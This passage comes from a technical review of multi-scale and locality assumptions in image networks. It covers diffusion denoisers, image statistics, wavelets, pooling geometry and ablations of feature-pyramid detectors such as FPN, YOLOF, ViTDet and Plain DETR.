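| Kamb and Ganguli, local and equivariant | 0.66 | 6.10 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 | 4.32 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 5.45 |
| Niedoba and colleagues, best version | 0.76 | 3.70 |
| A second trained network | 0.93 | 1.51 |

The correlation-based formula outperforms the equivariant one slightly by r² and more clearly by squared error. On a dataset of animal faces, the correlation-based formula had an r² of 0.38, while the local formula with square windows reached 0.60. So correlations may explain where locality comes from without always giving the best patches.

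The best version replaces yes-or-no patches with graded weights fitted to a trained network, and adds synthetic images to the training set. It still falls well short of the second trained network. Adding shifted copies of the training images helped at low noise but not consistently at higher noise, which is a reason to doubt that equivariance matters as much as locality.

Part of the remaining gap may be unavoidable for local formulas. Local denoisers can work in an early and a late phase of generation but necessarily fail in a narrow transition between them, according to *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, a conference talk from March 2026.

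### Images with a few possible values

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extended Kamb and Ganguli's theory to images in which each pixel takes one of K values. The noise leaves a pixel unchanged with probability α and otherwise replaces it with a random value. The best local equivariant denoiser weights each training patch by e^(−βd), where d is the number of pixels that differ from the noisy patch and β = ln(1 + αK/(1 − α)). With K = 8 and α = 0.5, each differing pixel divides a patch's weight by nine.

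On CIFAR-10 with eight possible pixel values, the formula and CNNs trained on 5,000 images agreed on the most likely value for 92.24% of predictions with a 3 by 3 window, 89.12% with 5 by 5 and 82.48% with 7 by 7. There are about 134 million possible 3 by 3 patches and about 10⁴⁴ possible 7 by 7 patches, but 5,000 images supply only about five million. As the training images cover a smaller share of the possible patches, the network's predictions depend more on how it generalises between patches, which the formula doesn't describe.

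The problem is greater in masked diffusion, where the noise hides some pixels and leaves the others unchanged. The ideal local denoiser then looks up training patches that match every visible pixel, and it can't make a prediction if no patch matches. Trained networks gave less extreme predictions even when an exact match existed. Bechara and colleagues could describe the networks' predictions only by fitting β to each network, and they attribute its value to the architecture and the training process. These experiments show what a local window does when the designer imposes one, but they don't test why a network with a wider view becomes local.

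### Training time and dataset size

Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that training time largely explains why practical diffusion models don't memorise. They trained U-Nets with 3 million to 201 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The networks first produced new images and later began to copy the training set. The number of training steps before copying began grew in proportion to the number of images. If this holds for larger datasets, 50,000 images would delay copying about 24 times as long as 2,048, and many millions would delay it beyond any realistic training run.

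This explains why the network learns general patterns and stops before it reaches the memorising solution, which neither account of locality explains. It also shows that a U-Net's architecture doesn't prevent copying, although these U-Nets included attention layers, which Kamb and Ganguli's theory leaves out.

Avoiding copies isn't enough to make good images, since pure noise is also new. Larger datasets delayed copying and improved the best image quality reached before it began. Larger networks also improved quality but started copying sooner, so the ratio of network size to dataset size can't explain both effects. Smaller batches and higher learning rates improved quality as well. Common measures of quality did not detect when the networks began copying, because the training and test images are so similar as groups that the generated images stayed almost equally distant from both sets.

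Marion and Wu kept the architecture fixed because a controlled comparison of different architectures "is delicate". Their experiments therefore can't show whether a convolutional network takes longer to start copying than a transformer trained on the same images.

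## What does multi-scale design assume about images, and how is it built?

A diffusion model needs a wide window early in generation and a narrow one later. A network that recognises objects needs both at once, because one photograph can contain two cars of the same size, one 10 metres away and the other 80 metres away, and the farther car appears an eighth as wide.

Multi-scale designs assume that objects appear at many sizes, that image statistics look similar at every scale, and that large structures consist of small ones. An image can satisfy some of these assumptions but not others. On a page of print, for example, words consist of letters, but nearly all the letters are the same size.

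### Image statistics across scales

Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of its cycles that fit across the picture, so low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies to fine detail. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, analysed six photographs of scenes in England and Greece, chosen to exclude buildings and roads. The amplitude of the waves fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency, so their power, which is the amplitude squared, fell roughly as 1/f². In two dimensions, the waves of frequency f form a ring of circumference 2πf. The total energy between any frequency F and its double is therefore

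∫ (k/f²) · 2πf df, from F to 2F, = 2πk · ln 2

where k is a constant. The result doesn't depend on F, so every doubling of frequency, or octave, contains the same energy. Stepping back from a scene moves each detail to a higher frequency but leaves this balance unchanged. Field did not expect every scene to follow the rule, and named a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions.

Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, tested the idea on 70 photographs of woods in New Jersey. They averaged the contrast over square blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide and compared the distributions. Once rescaled to the same spread, all six had the same shape, which was far from a bell curve. If the roughly 1,000 pixels in each of the largest blocks were independent, their averages would form nearly a bell curve, so the pixels must be correlated over long distances. Power fell with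 spatial frequency f as 1/f^(2−η), with η = 0.19, which gives each octave about 14% more energy than the one below it. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reports that even converting the images to pure black and white changed η only to 0.20.

This regularity describes a collection of images, as Ruderman and Bialek stress, and a single picture need not show it. Its cause is disputed. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) repeats the explanation that natural images are collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) describes simulated images whose spectra were nearly power-law even though the object sizes were exponentially distributed. The researchers who made those images credited occlusion, the hiding of one object by another. Mammograms also have power-law spectra, usually steeper ones, although X-rays form images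 very differently from reflected light. The spectrum is therefore weak evidence that objects occur at every size, and it can't show that an object should keep its label when its size changes.

### The Laplacian pyramid

Engineers used multi-scale representations long before neural networks dominated vision. Burt and Adelson (1983), in *The Laplacian Pyramid as a Compact Image Code*, smoothed an image, kept every second pixel in each direction, and repeated this on the smaller image. At each level they enlarged the smaller image, used it to predict the larger one, and stored only the error.

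Their smoothing used a 5 by 5 window, with weights such as 0.05, 0.25, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.05 along each direction. A simpler version averages each pair of numbers and enlarges the result by repeating every number. For the signal 4, 6, 10, 12, 8, 8, 3, 5, it gives:

| Level | Signal | Prediction from the level below in this table | Stored difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 6, 10, 12, 8, 8, 3, 5 | 5, 5, 11, 11, 8, 8, 4, 4 | −1, 1, −1, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1 |
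| 1 | 5, 11, 8, 4 | 8, 8, 6, 6 | −3, 3, 2, −2 |
| 2 | 8, 6 | 7, 7 | 1, −1 |
| 3 | 7 | None | 7 |

Decoding starts with 7, repeats it, and adds 1 and −1 to recover 8 and 6. Repeating each number and adding the next row of differences gives 5, 11, 8, 4. One more step restores the original signal exactly.

The pyramid contains 15 numbers instead of eight, but most of the differences are small. For images, the pyramid contains about a third more numbers than there are pixels. After rounding the differences, Burt and Adelson encoded two photographs at 1.58 and 0.73 bits per pixel, compared with 8 bits in the originals. They used the same weights to produce every level, which extends weight sharing from positions to sizes.

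### Wavelets and scattering

In the simplified pyramid, the two differences in each pair are always equal and opposite, so we need to keep only one. Keeping the second of each pair leaves 1, 1, 0, 1, then 3, −2, then −1, and the final average of 7. These eight numbers are a Haar wavelet transform of the signal, apart from scaling. A wavelet is a short wave whose weights add to zero, and a wavelet transform applies copies of it at many positions and sizes.

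Small distortions of an image change a wavelet's response less than a long wave's. Stretching a picture by 1% lowers every frequency by about 1%, so a wave of 10 cycles shifts by 0.1 cycles and a wave of 1,000 cycles shifts by 10. A detector tuned to exactly 1,000 cycles will then miss the second wave. A wavelet responds to a band of frequencies whose width is proportional to its central frequency, so the same stretch barely changes its response.

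Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, built a convolutional network from wavelets with no learned filters. It works as follows:

1. Convolve the image with scaled and rotated copies of one wavelet.
2. Replace each response with its magnitude, discarding the sign or phase.
3. Average the magnitudes over a large window to get one set of outputs.
4. Apply the wavelets again to the magnitudes from step 2, before averaging, and repeat.

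Without the second step, averaging over the whole image would always give zero, because the wavelet's weights add up to zero. The fourth step recovers detail that the averaging removes. The magnitude sequences 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, 0, 2, 0 have the same average, but a second wavelet responds only to the alternating sequence. Bruna and Mallat show two very different images that have the same outputs after one round of wavelets but different outputs after two.

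The scattering transform Φ also satisfies a stability condition. If τ(u) is the distance that a distortion moves the point u of an image x, then

change in Φ(x) ≤ C · (size of x) · (largest rate of change of τ)

where C is a constant. Shifting the whole image moves every point equally, so the right-hand side is zero. When the averaging window is smaller than the image, this invariance is only approximate and holds for shifts much smaller than the window.

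In 2012, Bruna and Mallat trained only a classifier on top of these fixed filters and obtained state-of-the-art results on handwritten digits and textures. For those tasks, a designer's assumptions about scale could replace learned filters. However, digits and textures vary less than photographs, so the result is weak evidence of how well fixed filters would work on ordinary scenes.

### Merging neighbours

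Most CNNs learn their filters but keep the pyramid's shape. They work in stages, each with a feature map half as wide and high as the one before. In the four main stages of a ResNet, neighbouring positions are 4, 8, 16 and 32 input pixels apart, so a 3 by 3 filter spans about 12 pixels in the first stage and 96 in the last. This design assumes that large structures consist of small ones and can be located less precisely. Each stage has its own weights, so the design doesn't assume that the same structures appear at every size. A network that learns to detect a small wheel in one stage doesn't automatically learn to detect a large wheel in the next.

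Hierarchical transformers add similar stages to attention. The Swin Transformer, introduced in 2021, cuts a 224 by 224 image into 56 × 56 = 3,136 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. It computes attention only inside windows of 7 by 7 patches, which takes about 154,000 comparisons per layer instead of 9.8 million. Every other layer shifts the windows by three patches so that information can cross their borders. Between stages, the network merges each 2 by 2 group of patches, which reduces the grid to 28, 14 and finally 7 patches per side, so one window covers the whole image in the last stage. Swin restores the bias toward nearby pixels that the original ViT mostly left out, but attention within each window still weights patches by their content.

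### Pooling affects which regions a network can relate

Both designs merge square blocks of neighbours. Cohen and Shashua (2016) proved in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* that, for a simplified class of networks, this choice affects which parts of an image a network can relate efficiently.

Divide the pixels into two sets, I and J, and write a function of the image as

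h(x) = g₁(x_I) · g′₁(x_J) + … + g_R(x_I) · g′_R(x_J)

where each g depends only on the pixels in I and each g′ only on those in J. The separation rank of h is the smallest R for which this is possible. A rank of 1 means that the function can't check whether the two sets are consistent with each other.

For example, let a and b be two pixels that are each 0 or 1. The function ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and its separation rank is 2. Checking that n separate pairs all match means multiplying n such expressions. This produces 2ⁿ terms, and no shorter sum gives the same function. A test of whether the left half of a binary image mirrors the right half therefore has separation rank 2ⁿ across the two halves, where n is the number of pixels in each half.

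Cohen and Shashua's networks alternate 1 by 1 convolutions with pooling that multiplies groups of four values. In a 32 by 32 image with standard 2 by 2 pooling, the left and right halves first interact in the last of five pooling steps, when each quadrant has been reduced to one number per channel. The separation rank across the two halves therefore can't exceed the number of channels in the last hidden layer. With 128 channels in that layer, the network can't compute exactly whether even eight mirrored pairs match, because that requires a rank of 2⁸ = 256.

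The limit is very different for two sets of pixels arranged like the black and white squares of a chessboard. The image has 256 blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, and each block then contains pixels from both sets. With at least two channels, the network can reach a separation rank of at least 2²⁵⁶ across these sets. Almost all settings of its weights reach the maximum possible rank.

A network can instead pool each position with its reflections across the vertical and horizontal centre lines. Every group then combines positions from the left and right halves from the first step, so the network can reach a rank of at least 2²⁵⁶ across the two halves. However, it is inefficient at relating many of the finely interleaved sets of positions that suit square pooling.

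Cohen and Shashua tested deep networks with square and mirror pooling on 32 by 32 images of random blobs with holes, using 20,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing. Square pooling did much better at judging how solid the blobs were, which depends on neighbouring pixels, while mirror pooling did much better at judging left-right symmetry. A network with one hidden layer of 4,096 channels reached about 62% accuracy on the first task and 77% on the second, below both deep networks. The theory predicts this weakness, because such a network's separation rank can't exceed its number of channels, however the image is divided.

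The proof doesn't cover ordinary CNNs, which usually pool with averages or maxima instead of products and have overlapping filters in their later layers. In experiments with average and max pooling, each of the two geometries kept its advantage on the same tasks. So the shape of the pooling windows is a bias, and the usual square windows suit images in which neighbouring pixels are most strongly related.

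### Wide context at full resolution

Merging neighbouring features lowers resolution, which is a problem for semantic segmentation. The network needs wide context to recognise an object, but it also needs fine resolution to label each pixel along its outline.

Parallel filters of different sizes address the first need. The Inception networks of 2014 applied filters 1, 3 and 5 pixels wide to the same feature map and stacked their outputs. This design assumes that the useful filter size varies across an image, and later layers learn how much weight to give each output. However, large filters need many more weights and more computation. Connecting one input channel to one output channel takes 9 weights with a 3 by 3 filter and 225 with a 15 by 15 filter.

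Dilated convolution widens a filter by leaving gaps between the inputs it combines. In one dimension, the output with dilation l is

y[t] = Σ f[j] · x[t − l·j]

With a dilation of 4, the edge filter described earlier computes x[t+4] − x[t−4] instead of x[t+1] − x[t−1], using the same weights. Yu and Koltun (2015), in *Multi-Scale Context Aggregation by Dilated Convolutions*, stacked 3 by 3 layers whose dilation doubled at each step. Layers with dilations of 1, 2 and 4 give receptive fields 3, 7 and 15 positions wide, with 27 weights per pair of channels in total. Three layers without dilation reach a width of only 7. Every dilated layer still produces an output at every position. The design assumes that distant context matters and that a sparse combination of distant features can capture it.

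Yu and Koltun adapted VGG16 by removing its last two pooling layers and dilating the later filters to compensate, so they could start from the weights of a network trained for classification. Their network achieved an average overlap of 67.6% between predicted and true regions on the test set of Pascal VOC 2012, a standard segmentation benchmark, compared with 62.2% and 62.1% for two earlier adaptations of VGG16.

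They then trained a version on additional images and added a context module of seven 3 by 3 layers, with dilations up to 16, followed by a 1 by 1 layer. The module raised the overlap on the validation set from 69.8% to 71.3%, and a version with more channels raised it to 72.1%. The module added depth and weights as well as wider context, so dilation may not account for all of the gain.

Yu and Koltun's context module did not help at first, because standard random starting weights worked badly. They then set every filter to copy its input unchanged, and training improved on that starting point. The module's assumptions about scale were the same in both cases, but anyone who had tried only random weights would have concluded that the wider context was useless.

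*Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) describes the DeepLab family, which applies filters with different dilations in parallel to capture objects and their surroundings at multiple scales.

### Sharing filters across sizes

None of these neural designs guarantees that a network will recognise a pattern when it changes size. Scale-equivariant networks add that guarantee, at least approximately, by applying every filter at several sizes. Leaving out a scaling factor, the response to an image f at size s and position t is

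h(s, t) = Σ f(x) · ψ((x − t)/s), summed over positions x

where ψ is the filter. If the image doubles in size, a response at (s, t) moves to (2s, 2t). The feature map therefore has an extra axis for size, and later layers apply filters along that axis too. Taking an average or maximum over it at the end makes the output less dependent on the size of the pattern. Doing so in every layer would lose the relative sizes of parts, such as whether an eye is the right size for a face.

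Changes of size are harder to handle than shifts. Shifting an image by a whole number of pixels is exact except at the borders, but shrinking it to 90% requires estimating values between pixels. A network can also cover only a limited range of sizes, so any guarantee about how it responds to resizing fails at the ends of that range.

Wimmer, Golkov and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Equivariant Deep Learning for 3D Data*, extended the method from flat images to medical scans. They used four sizes, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and built each filter from 27 fixed smooth functions, learning only how much of each to include. The task was to mark tumours in brain scans. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the marked and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes. These are the results when both networks also trained on randomly rescaled scans:

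| Size of test scans | Scale-equivariant network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.876 | 0.846 |
| 90% | 0.875 | 0.854 |
| 80% | 0.877 | 0.848 |
| 70% | 0.868 | 0.840 |

The scale-equivariant network scored higher at every size, but its lead was almost the same at the original size (0.030) as at 70% (0.028). Augmentation had already made the ordinary network fairly robust to rescaling, so better handling of resized scans can't explain most of the difference. Sharing filters may have helped the network learn tumour features that occur at several sizes within the original scans. The smooth filters may also have contributed, since they add their own bias by limiting each 5 by 5 by 5 filter to 27 free weights instead of 125.

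The advantage was much larger with only 10 or 15 training scans, where the scale-equivariant network did up to three times as well as the ordinary one. This fits the earlier results on weight sharing across positions.

### The U-Net's skip connections

Scale-equivariant networks still have to combine wide context with precise outlines, and Wimmer and colleagues built theirs on the U-Net. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox designed the original for microscope images in *U-Net* (2015). Its downsampling path repeats two 3 by 3 convolutions and a 2 by 2 max pooling step four times, halving the resolution and doubling the number of channels each time. Neighbouring positions are then 16 pixels apart, too far to locate a thin cell membrane.

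On the way up, the network enlarges the coarse feature map and halves its number of channels. A skip connection then appends the channels of the map with matching resolution from the way down. Two more convolutions combine the two sets of channels, and the process repeats until the map is close to the original resolution. A final 1 by 1 convolution gives each pixel a class. The design assumes that wide context determines what a region is, local detail determines where it ends, and the network can join the two by position.

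Ronneberger and colleagues trained the network on 30 images of insect nerve tissue and achieved a lower error on the benchmark's main measure than an earlier network that classified each pixel from the patch around it. On two sets of cell images, with 35 and 20 partly labelled training images, its overlap scores were 92% and 77.5%, compared with 83% and 46% for the next best entries. Besides using skip connections, the researchers elastically distorted the training images, which they considered essential with so few examples, and gave extra weight to the narrow gaps between touching cells. The scores therefore show that the whole method worked, but don't isolate the contribution of the skip connections.

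### The Feature Pyramid Network

A U-Net makes its predictions from one fine map. Object detection, where the network draws a box around each object and names it, has to handle objects of very different sizes. Running a CNN on several resized copies of the image works well but can take about four times as long, and training on all the copies at once needs too much memory. A CNN already computes maps at several resolutions, but its fine maps come from early layers, which have learned only simple features, so a small object would have to be recognised from edges and textures.

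Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, solved this by passing information from the coarse maps back to the fine ones. The Feature Pyramid Network (FPN) has these parts:

1. **Bottom-up path.** An ordinary CNN processes the image once. The FPN takes the last map from each of four stages, C₂ to C₅, whose positions are 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart. For an image 800 pixels wide, the maps are 200, 100, 50 and 25 positions wide.
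2. **Top-down path.** A 1 by 1 convolution converts C₅ to 256 channels. The network then doubles the map's width and height by repeating each value.
3. **Lateral connections.** Another 1 by 1 convolution converts C₄ to 256 channels, and the network adds the result to the enlarged map, position by position. It repeats this with C₃ and C₂.
4. **Output maps.** A 3 by 3 convolution smooths each combined map to reduce the aliasing that enlargement causes. This gives P₂ to P₅, all with 256 channels.
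5. **Shared heads.** A head is a small network that classifies a box and adjusts its edges. The same head, with the same weights, works on every level.

The enlarged map indicates what is present, and the lateral connection provides more precise positions. The U-Net joins its maps in a similar way, but appends channels instead of adding values. The larger difference is that the FPN makes predictions at every level.

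The detector has to choose a level for each candidate box. A box of width w and height h, measured in pixels, goes to level

k = ⌊4 + log₂(√(wh)/224)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The reference size of 224 pixels is the usual width of ImageNet training images. For a box 112 pixels wide and high, log₂(112/224) = −1, so it goes to level 3. For a box of 448 pixels, log₂(448/224) = 1, so it goes to level 5. Only the area matters, so a box of 448 by 112 pixels goes to level 4, like a square of 224.

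| Square box | Level | Distance between positions | Width of the box in positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 3 | 8 pixels | 14 |
| 224 pixels | 4 | 16 pixels | 14 |
| 448 pixels | 5 | 32 pixels | 14 |

One head can serve all the levels because an object that doubles in size moves up a level and covers the same number of positions as before (last column). Sizes in between match less exactly. For example, a box of 220 pixels goes to level 3 and covers 27.5 positions. The detector pools every box into a 7 by 7 grid before passing it to the head.

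An earlier step in the detector, which proposes the candidate boxes, uses the levels in the same way. It compares the image with reference boxes in three shapes and assigns one box size to each level, from an area of 32² pixels on P₂ to 512² on an extra coarse level, P₆.

Shared heads assume that an object's features look alike at every level once its size has been adjusted for. Lin, Dollár and colleagues also tried a separate head for each level in the proposal step and found similar accuracy. They concluded that the levels contain similarly advanced features, as shared heads require. The similar accuracy also means that sharing weights across sizes added little on this dataset, where about 115,000 training images were enough for separate heads to learn each size independently.

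## Do feature pyramids help because of multi-scale features or because they ease training?

The Feature Pyramid Network (FPN) combines coarse and fine feature maps, gives the detector higher-resolution maps, and assigns objects of different sizes to different levels, which changes what each level has to learn. Later experiments varied these factors separately, and researchers disagree about which of them matters.

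### Average precision and panoptic quality

Both usual scores depend on overlap, the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Average precision (AP) for one class is computed from a list of the detector's boxes, ranked by confidence. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is precision averaged over all levels of recall.

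Suppose the test images contain four cars, and the detector's five boxes are, in order, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first and second cars and 3/4 when it finds the third. It never finds the fourth, which counts as 0, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.69, or 69 points. COCO, the standard detection benchmark, averages AP over 80 classes and ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. It also gives separate scores for small objects, which cover less than 32² pixels, and for medium and large ones.

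Panoptic quality (PQ) scores a task in which the network gives every pixel a class and also separates countable objects, such as people. A predicted segment matches a real one of the same class if their overlap is above 0.5. For each class,

PQ = (sum of the matched overlaps) / (matches + ½ · unmatched predictions + ½ · missed segments)

With three matches that overlap by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, one unmatched prediction and one missed segment, PQ is 2.4/4 = 0.6, or 60 points.

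### The original ablations

Lin, Dollár and colleagues compared the feature pyramid network (FPN) with a detector that used a single feature map from the same 50-layer ResNet, with positions 16 input pixels apart. The FPN raised average precision (AP) from 31.6 to 33.9. It gained 4.6 points on small objects but lost 1.3 on large ones.

They also tested the detector's two steps separately. The first step proposes candidate boxes. They scored it by average recall, which is the share of real objects that the best 1,000 boxes cover, averaged over overlap thresholds. The second step classifies the boxes, and for this test they gave every version the same proposals.

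| Feature maps | Average recall of proposals | AP with fixed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| One map | 48.3 | 31.9 |
| Full FPN | 56.3 | 33.9 |
| FPN without the top-down path | 49.5 | 24.9 |
| FPN without lateral connections | 46.1 | 31.3 |
| Finest FPN level only | 51.3 | 33.4 |

Without the top-down path, the fine levels contain only the simple features of early layers, and AP is lower than with the single map. Using several resolutions is therefore not enough if the features at some of them are weak.

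The detector in the last row keeps the combined features but doesn't divide objects by size. Recall falls by 5.0 points, but AP falls by only 0.5. Lin, Dollár and colleagues explain that the proposal step is sensitive to object size because it slides a fixed-size window over the map, while the second step resizes every box to the same grid. The AP of 33.4 depends on proposals from the full pyramid, so it doesn't show how well a detector would work without one.

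### One input or many, one output or many

*You Only Look One-level Feature* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested the effects of the FPN's inputs and outputs separately in RetinaNet, a detector that predicts boxes directly at every position without first proposing candidates. RetinaNet's FPN takes three feature maps from the backbone (the pre-trained network that computes the features) and produces five levels.

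| | Five output levels | One output level |
|---|---|---|
| Three input maps | Standard FPN | Loses more than 12 points of AP |
| One input map | Loses less than 1 point | Loses more than 12 points |

Combining maps from different depths therefore added little here, but having several output levels made a large difference. Chen and colleagues concluded that the FPN works mainly because it splits a hard optimisation problem into easier ones, each covering a range of object sizes.

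The small loss with one input is hard to reconcile with the original FPN ablations. With one input, all five levels come from the coarsest map, much as in the FPN without lateral connections, which lost 10.2 points of recall and 2.6 points of AP. RetinaNet's finest level has positions 8 pixels apart instead of 4, so it enlarges the coarse map less. That may explain part of the difference, since the recall lost without lateral connections was mostly on small objects.

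The loss of more than 12 points is also specific to this kind of detector and to a very coarse map, with positions 32 pixels apart. In the two-step detector of Lin, Dollár and colleagues, replacing the pyramid with one map lowered the score by 2.3 points with positions 16 pixels apart and by 5.9 points with positions 32 pixels apart.

### Recovering the loss with one output

Chen and colleagues then built YOLOF, a detector with one input map and one output map, and identified two reasons for the loss.

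One reason is how training targets are assigned. RetinaNet compares each object with reference boxes at every position and counts a box as a correct match if their overlap is above 0.5. Putting all the reference boxes on one coarse map reduces their number from about 100,000 to 5,000, and large objects get most of the matches. A square object centred on one of the map's positions matches 61 reference boxes if it is 512 pixels wide, but only one if it is 32 pixels wide. A 32-pixel object halfway between two positions matches none. YOLOF instead matches each object, whatever its size, with its four nearest reference boxes and ignores matches with very little overlap.

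The other reason is that all units on a single map have receptive fields of the same size, which suits only objects of some sizes. YOLOF's dilated encoder adds four blocks, whose 3 by 3 filters have dilations of 2, 4, 6 and 8. A shortcut around each block adds its input to its output, so the final map combines features with narrow and wide receptive fields.

These are the AP scores with and without each change:

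| | RetinaNet's matching | Balanced matching |
|---|---|---|
| Without the dilated encoder | 21.1 | 33.8 |
| With the dilated encoder | 29.1 | 37.7 |

YOLOF achieves the same final score as a RetinaNet with comparable improvements and runs about 2.5 times as fast. It scores 3.1 points lower on small objects but 3.3 points higher on large ones.

### Does YOLOF prove the optimisation reading?

Balanced matching gives the network no new features and changes only which predictions count as correct during training, yet it adds 12.7 points without the dilated encoder and 8.6 with it. A large part of the FPN's benefit to RetinaNet therefore comes from balanced training targets, which supports Chen and colleagues. However, balanced matching doesn't ease optimisation in the narrow sense of helping SGD reach a lower error on the same objective, because it changes the objective.

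The dilated encoder is harder to reconcile with their account, because it puts several receptive-field sizes back into the network. Once the matching is balanced, the encoder adds 3.9 points. Four blocks without dilation add 1.7 points, so extra depth explains part of the gain. Dilation adds the remaining 2.2 and helps large objects most, raising their AP from 48.4 to 53.2, as we would expect if the single map had lacked wide context.

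The shortcuts could help by providing multi-scale features or by easing training. With dilation, removing them lowers the score by 3.6 points, which Chen and colleagues attribute to losing the combined receptive fields. But removing them also lowers the score by 2.9 points without dilation, when the blocks widen the receptive field much less. Shortcuts generally make deep networks easier to train, and that may be most of their effect here.

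The experiments show that RetinaNet can do without combining maps from different depths, but not that it can do without multi-scale features. Assigning objects of different sizes to different levels is also an assumption about scale, even if it mainly helps during training.

### A pyramid made from one map

A ViT allows a cleaner test because all its layers have the same resolution. In *Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2022) built a detector called ViTDet on a ViT whose positions are 16 pixels apart. They resized only its last map, using separate small convolutional layers to make four maps with spacings of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, and passed no information between the four.

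| Pyramid | AP, Base model | AP, Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| FPN using four depths of the ViT | 50.3 | 54.4 |
| FPN using only the last map | 50.9 | 54.6 |
| Separate maps made from the last map | 51.2 | 54.6 |

The simple pyramid gained as much as either FPN. In another test with the Large model, Li, Mao and colleagues used learned layers only for the finest map and made the others by averaging neighbouring positions. No layer then had weights specific to one size, but AP was still 54.5.

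These results agree with YOLOF's finding that a detector doesn't need to combine maps from different depths, but Li, Mao and colleagues explain the benefit of a pyramid differently. They hypothesize that it comes from having a set of scales and assigning each box to the level that matches its size, as the FPN does. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from Chen and colleagues' explanation, because assigning boxes to different levels also changes what each level trains on.

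Feature pyramids may also help because they add resolution. The version without a pyramid used a feature map with positions 16 pixels apart, while the pyramids included a map with positions 4 pixels apart. Li, Mao and colleagues don't compare the pyramids with a version that uses only the finer map.

They also found that a plain ViT depends heavily on its pre-training. In masked pre-training, the network learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, without labels. This gave the Large model 4.0 more points of AP than pre-training on ImageNet-21k labels. A hierarchical transformer of similar size gained only 1.3 points from the same change. The ViT led that transformer by 2.0 points when only the ViT had masked pre-training, but by 0.7 when both had it. Li, Mao and colleagues suggest that masked pre-training can make up for the plain ViT's lack of built-in assumptions about scale.

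### Detectors with a single scale

DETR, introduced in 2020, removed both the pyramid and the reference boxes. It uses a fixed set of learned vectors, called queries. Each query gathers information from the feature map by attention and produces either one box or a "no object" label. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with one query, so large objects don't get more matches than small ones. Later versions brought back multi-scale maps, which improved accuracy and sped up training.

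Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *DETR Doesn't Need Multi-Scale or Locality Design*, removed the multi-scale maps again in a detector called Plain DETR. They varied the inputs and outputs much as Chen and colleagues had done, but they also varied the resolution of the single output and the pre-training:

| Input maps | Output maps | AP, supervised pre-training | AP, masked pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
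| Three | Three | 49.6 | 51.1 |
| Three | One, spacing 32 pixels | 47.0 | 50.3 |
| Three | One, spacing 8 pixels | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| One | One, spacing 32 pixels | 46.4 | 50.2 |
| One | One, spacing 8 pixels | 48.7 | 50.9 |

With three inputs, one fine output map did as well as three output maps, even without masked pre-training, while a single coarse map scored 2.6 points lower. This suggests that the extra output levels in this detector help mainly by providing higher resolution. Using a single output did not cause the large loss reported in YOLOF, probably because DETR's matching doesn't depend on how many reference boxes lie near an object. This supports the view that RetinaNet needs several levels mostly to balance its training targets.

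Using three input feature maps instead of one added 1.0 point with supervised pre-training and the finer output, but gave no gain with masked pre-training.

Plain DETR still relies on some assumptions about scale, despite its paper's title. In these tests its backbone was a Swin Transformer, so even the single input map comes from a multi-scale network. Its attention also includes a learned adjustment based on where each pixel lies relative to two corners of the predicted box, which gives the detector the box's size. When Lin, Yuan and colleagues replaced the two corners with the box's centre, AP fell from 50.9 to 48.0. But a version they built on a plain ViT scored 53.8 AP, against 53.7 for a multi-scale detector with the same backbone.

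Nguyen, Oswald and Snoek (2023), in *SimPLR*, object that Plain DETR still uses multi-scale features to generate its proposals. Their detector uses a single feature map throughout, and they say it moves the multi-scale bias into attention. Each position attends to regions of four sizes, starting from 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels, and learned weights set how much each size contributes. Positions on small objects rely mainly on the smallest regions, while those on larger objects use a wider mix.

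SimPLR scored 55.7 AP, compared with 55.4 for a similar detector with a feature pyramid, and ran about 40% faster. In shorter training runs, it scored 55.4, compared with 53.6 for a single-map version without the four sizes. Part of that gap comes from resolution, because the simpler version uses the ViT's map directly, with positions 16 pixels apart, while SimPLR enlarges it to a spacing of 8. With a spacing of 16, SimPLR scored 54.3, so the choice of sizes adds 0.7 points at equal resolution and the finer map adds the other 1.1.

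### Removing one component at a time

Segmentation needs more precise outlines than detection, so it should be a harder test for a network with one resolution. Kerssies, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model*, started from a strong system built around a ViT and removed its specialised parts in five steps:

1. **Adapter.** A convolutional network runs beside the ViT, exchanges information with it and supplies maps at four resolutions. In its place, Kerssies and colleagues used a simple pyramid like ViTDet's.
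2. **Pixel decoder.** This module combines the four maps by attention. Without it, the pyramid feeds the next module directly.
3. **Multi-scale processing.** The queries, which here each predict the class and shape of one segment, now use only the ViT's own map. The network still enlarges that map to draw the final outlines.
4. **Transformer decoder.** Instead of going through a separate module, the queries join the image patches in the ViT's last four layers.
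5. **Masked attention.** Masking lets each query use only the region that it currently predicts. Training now phases this restriction out.

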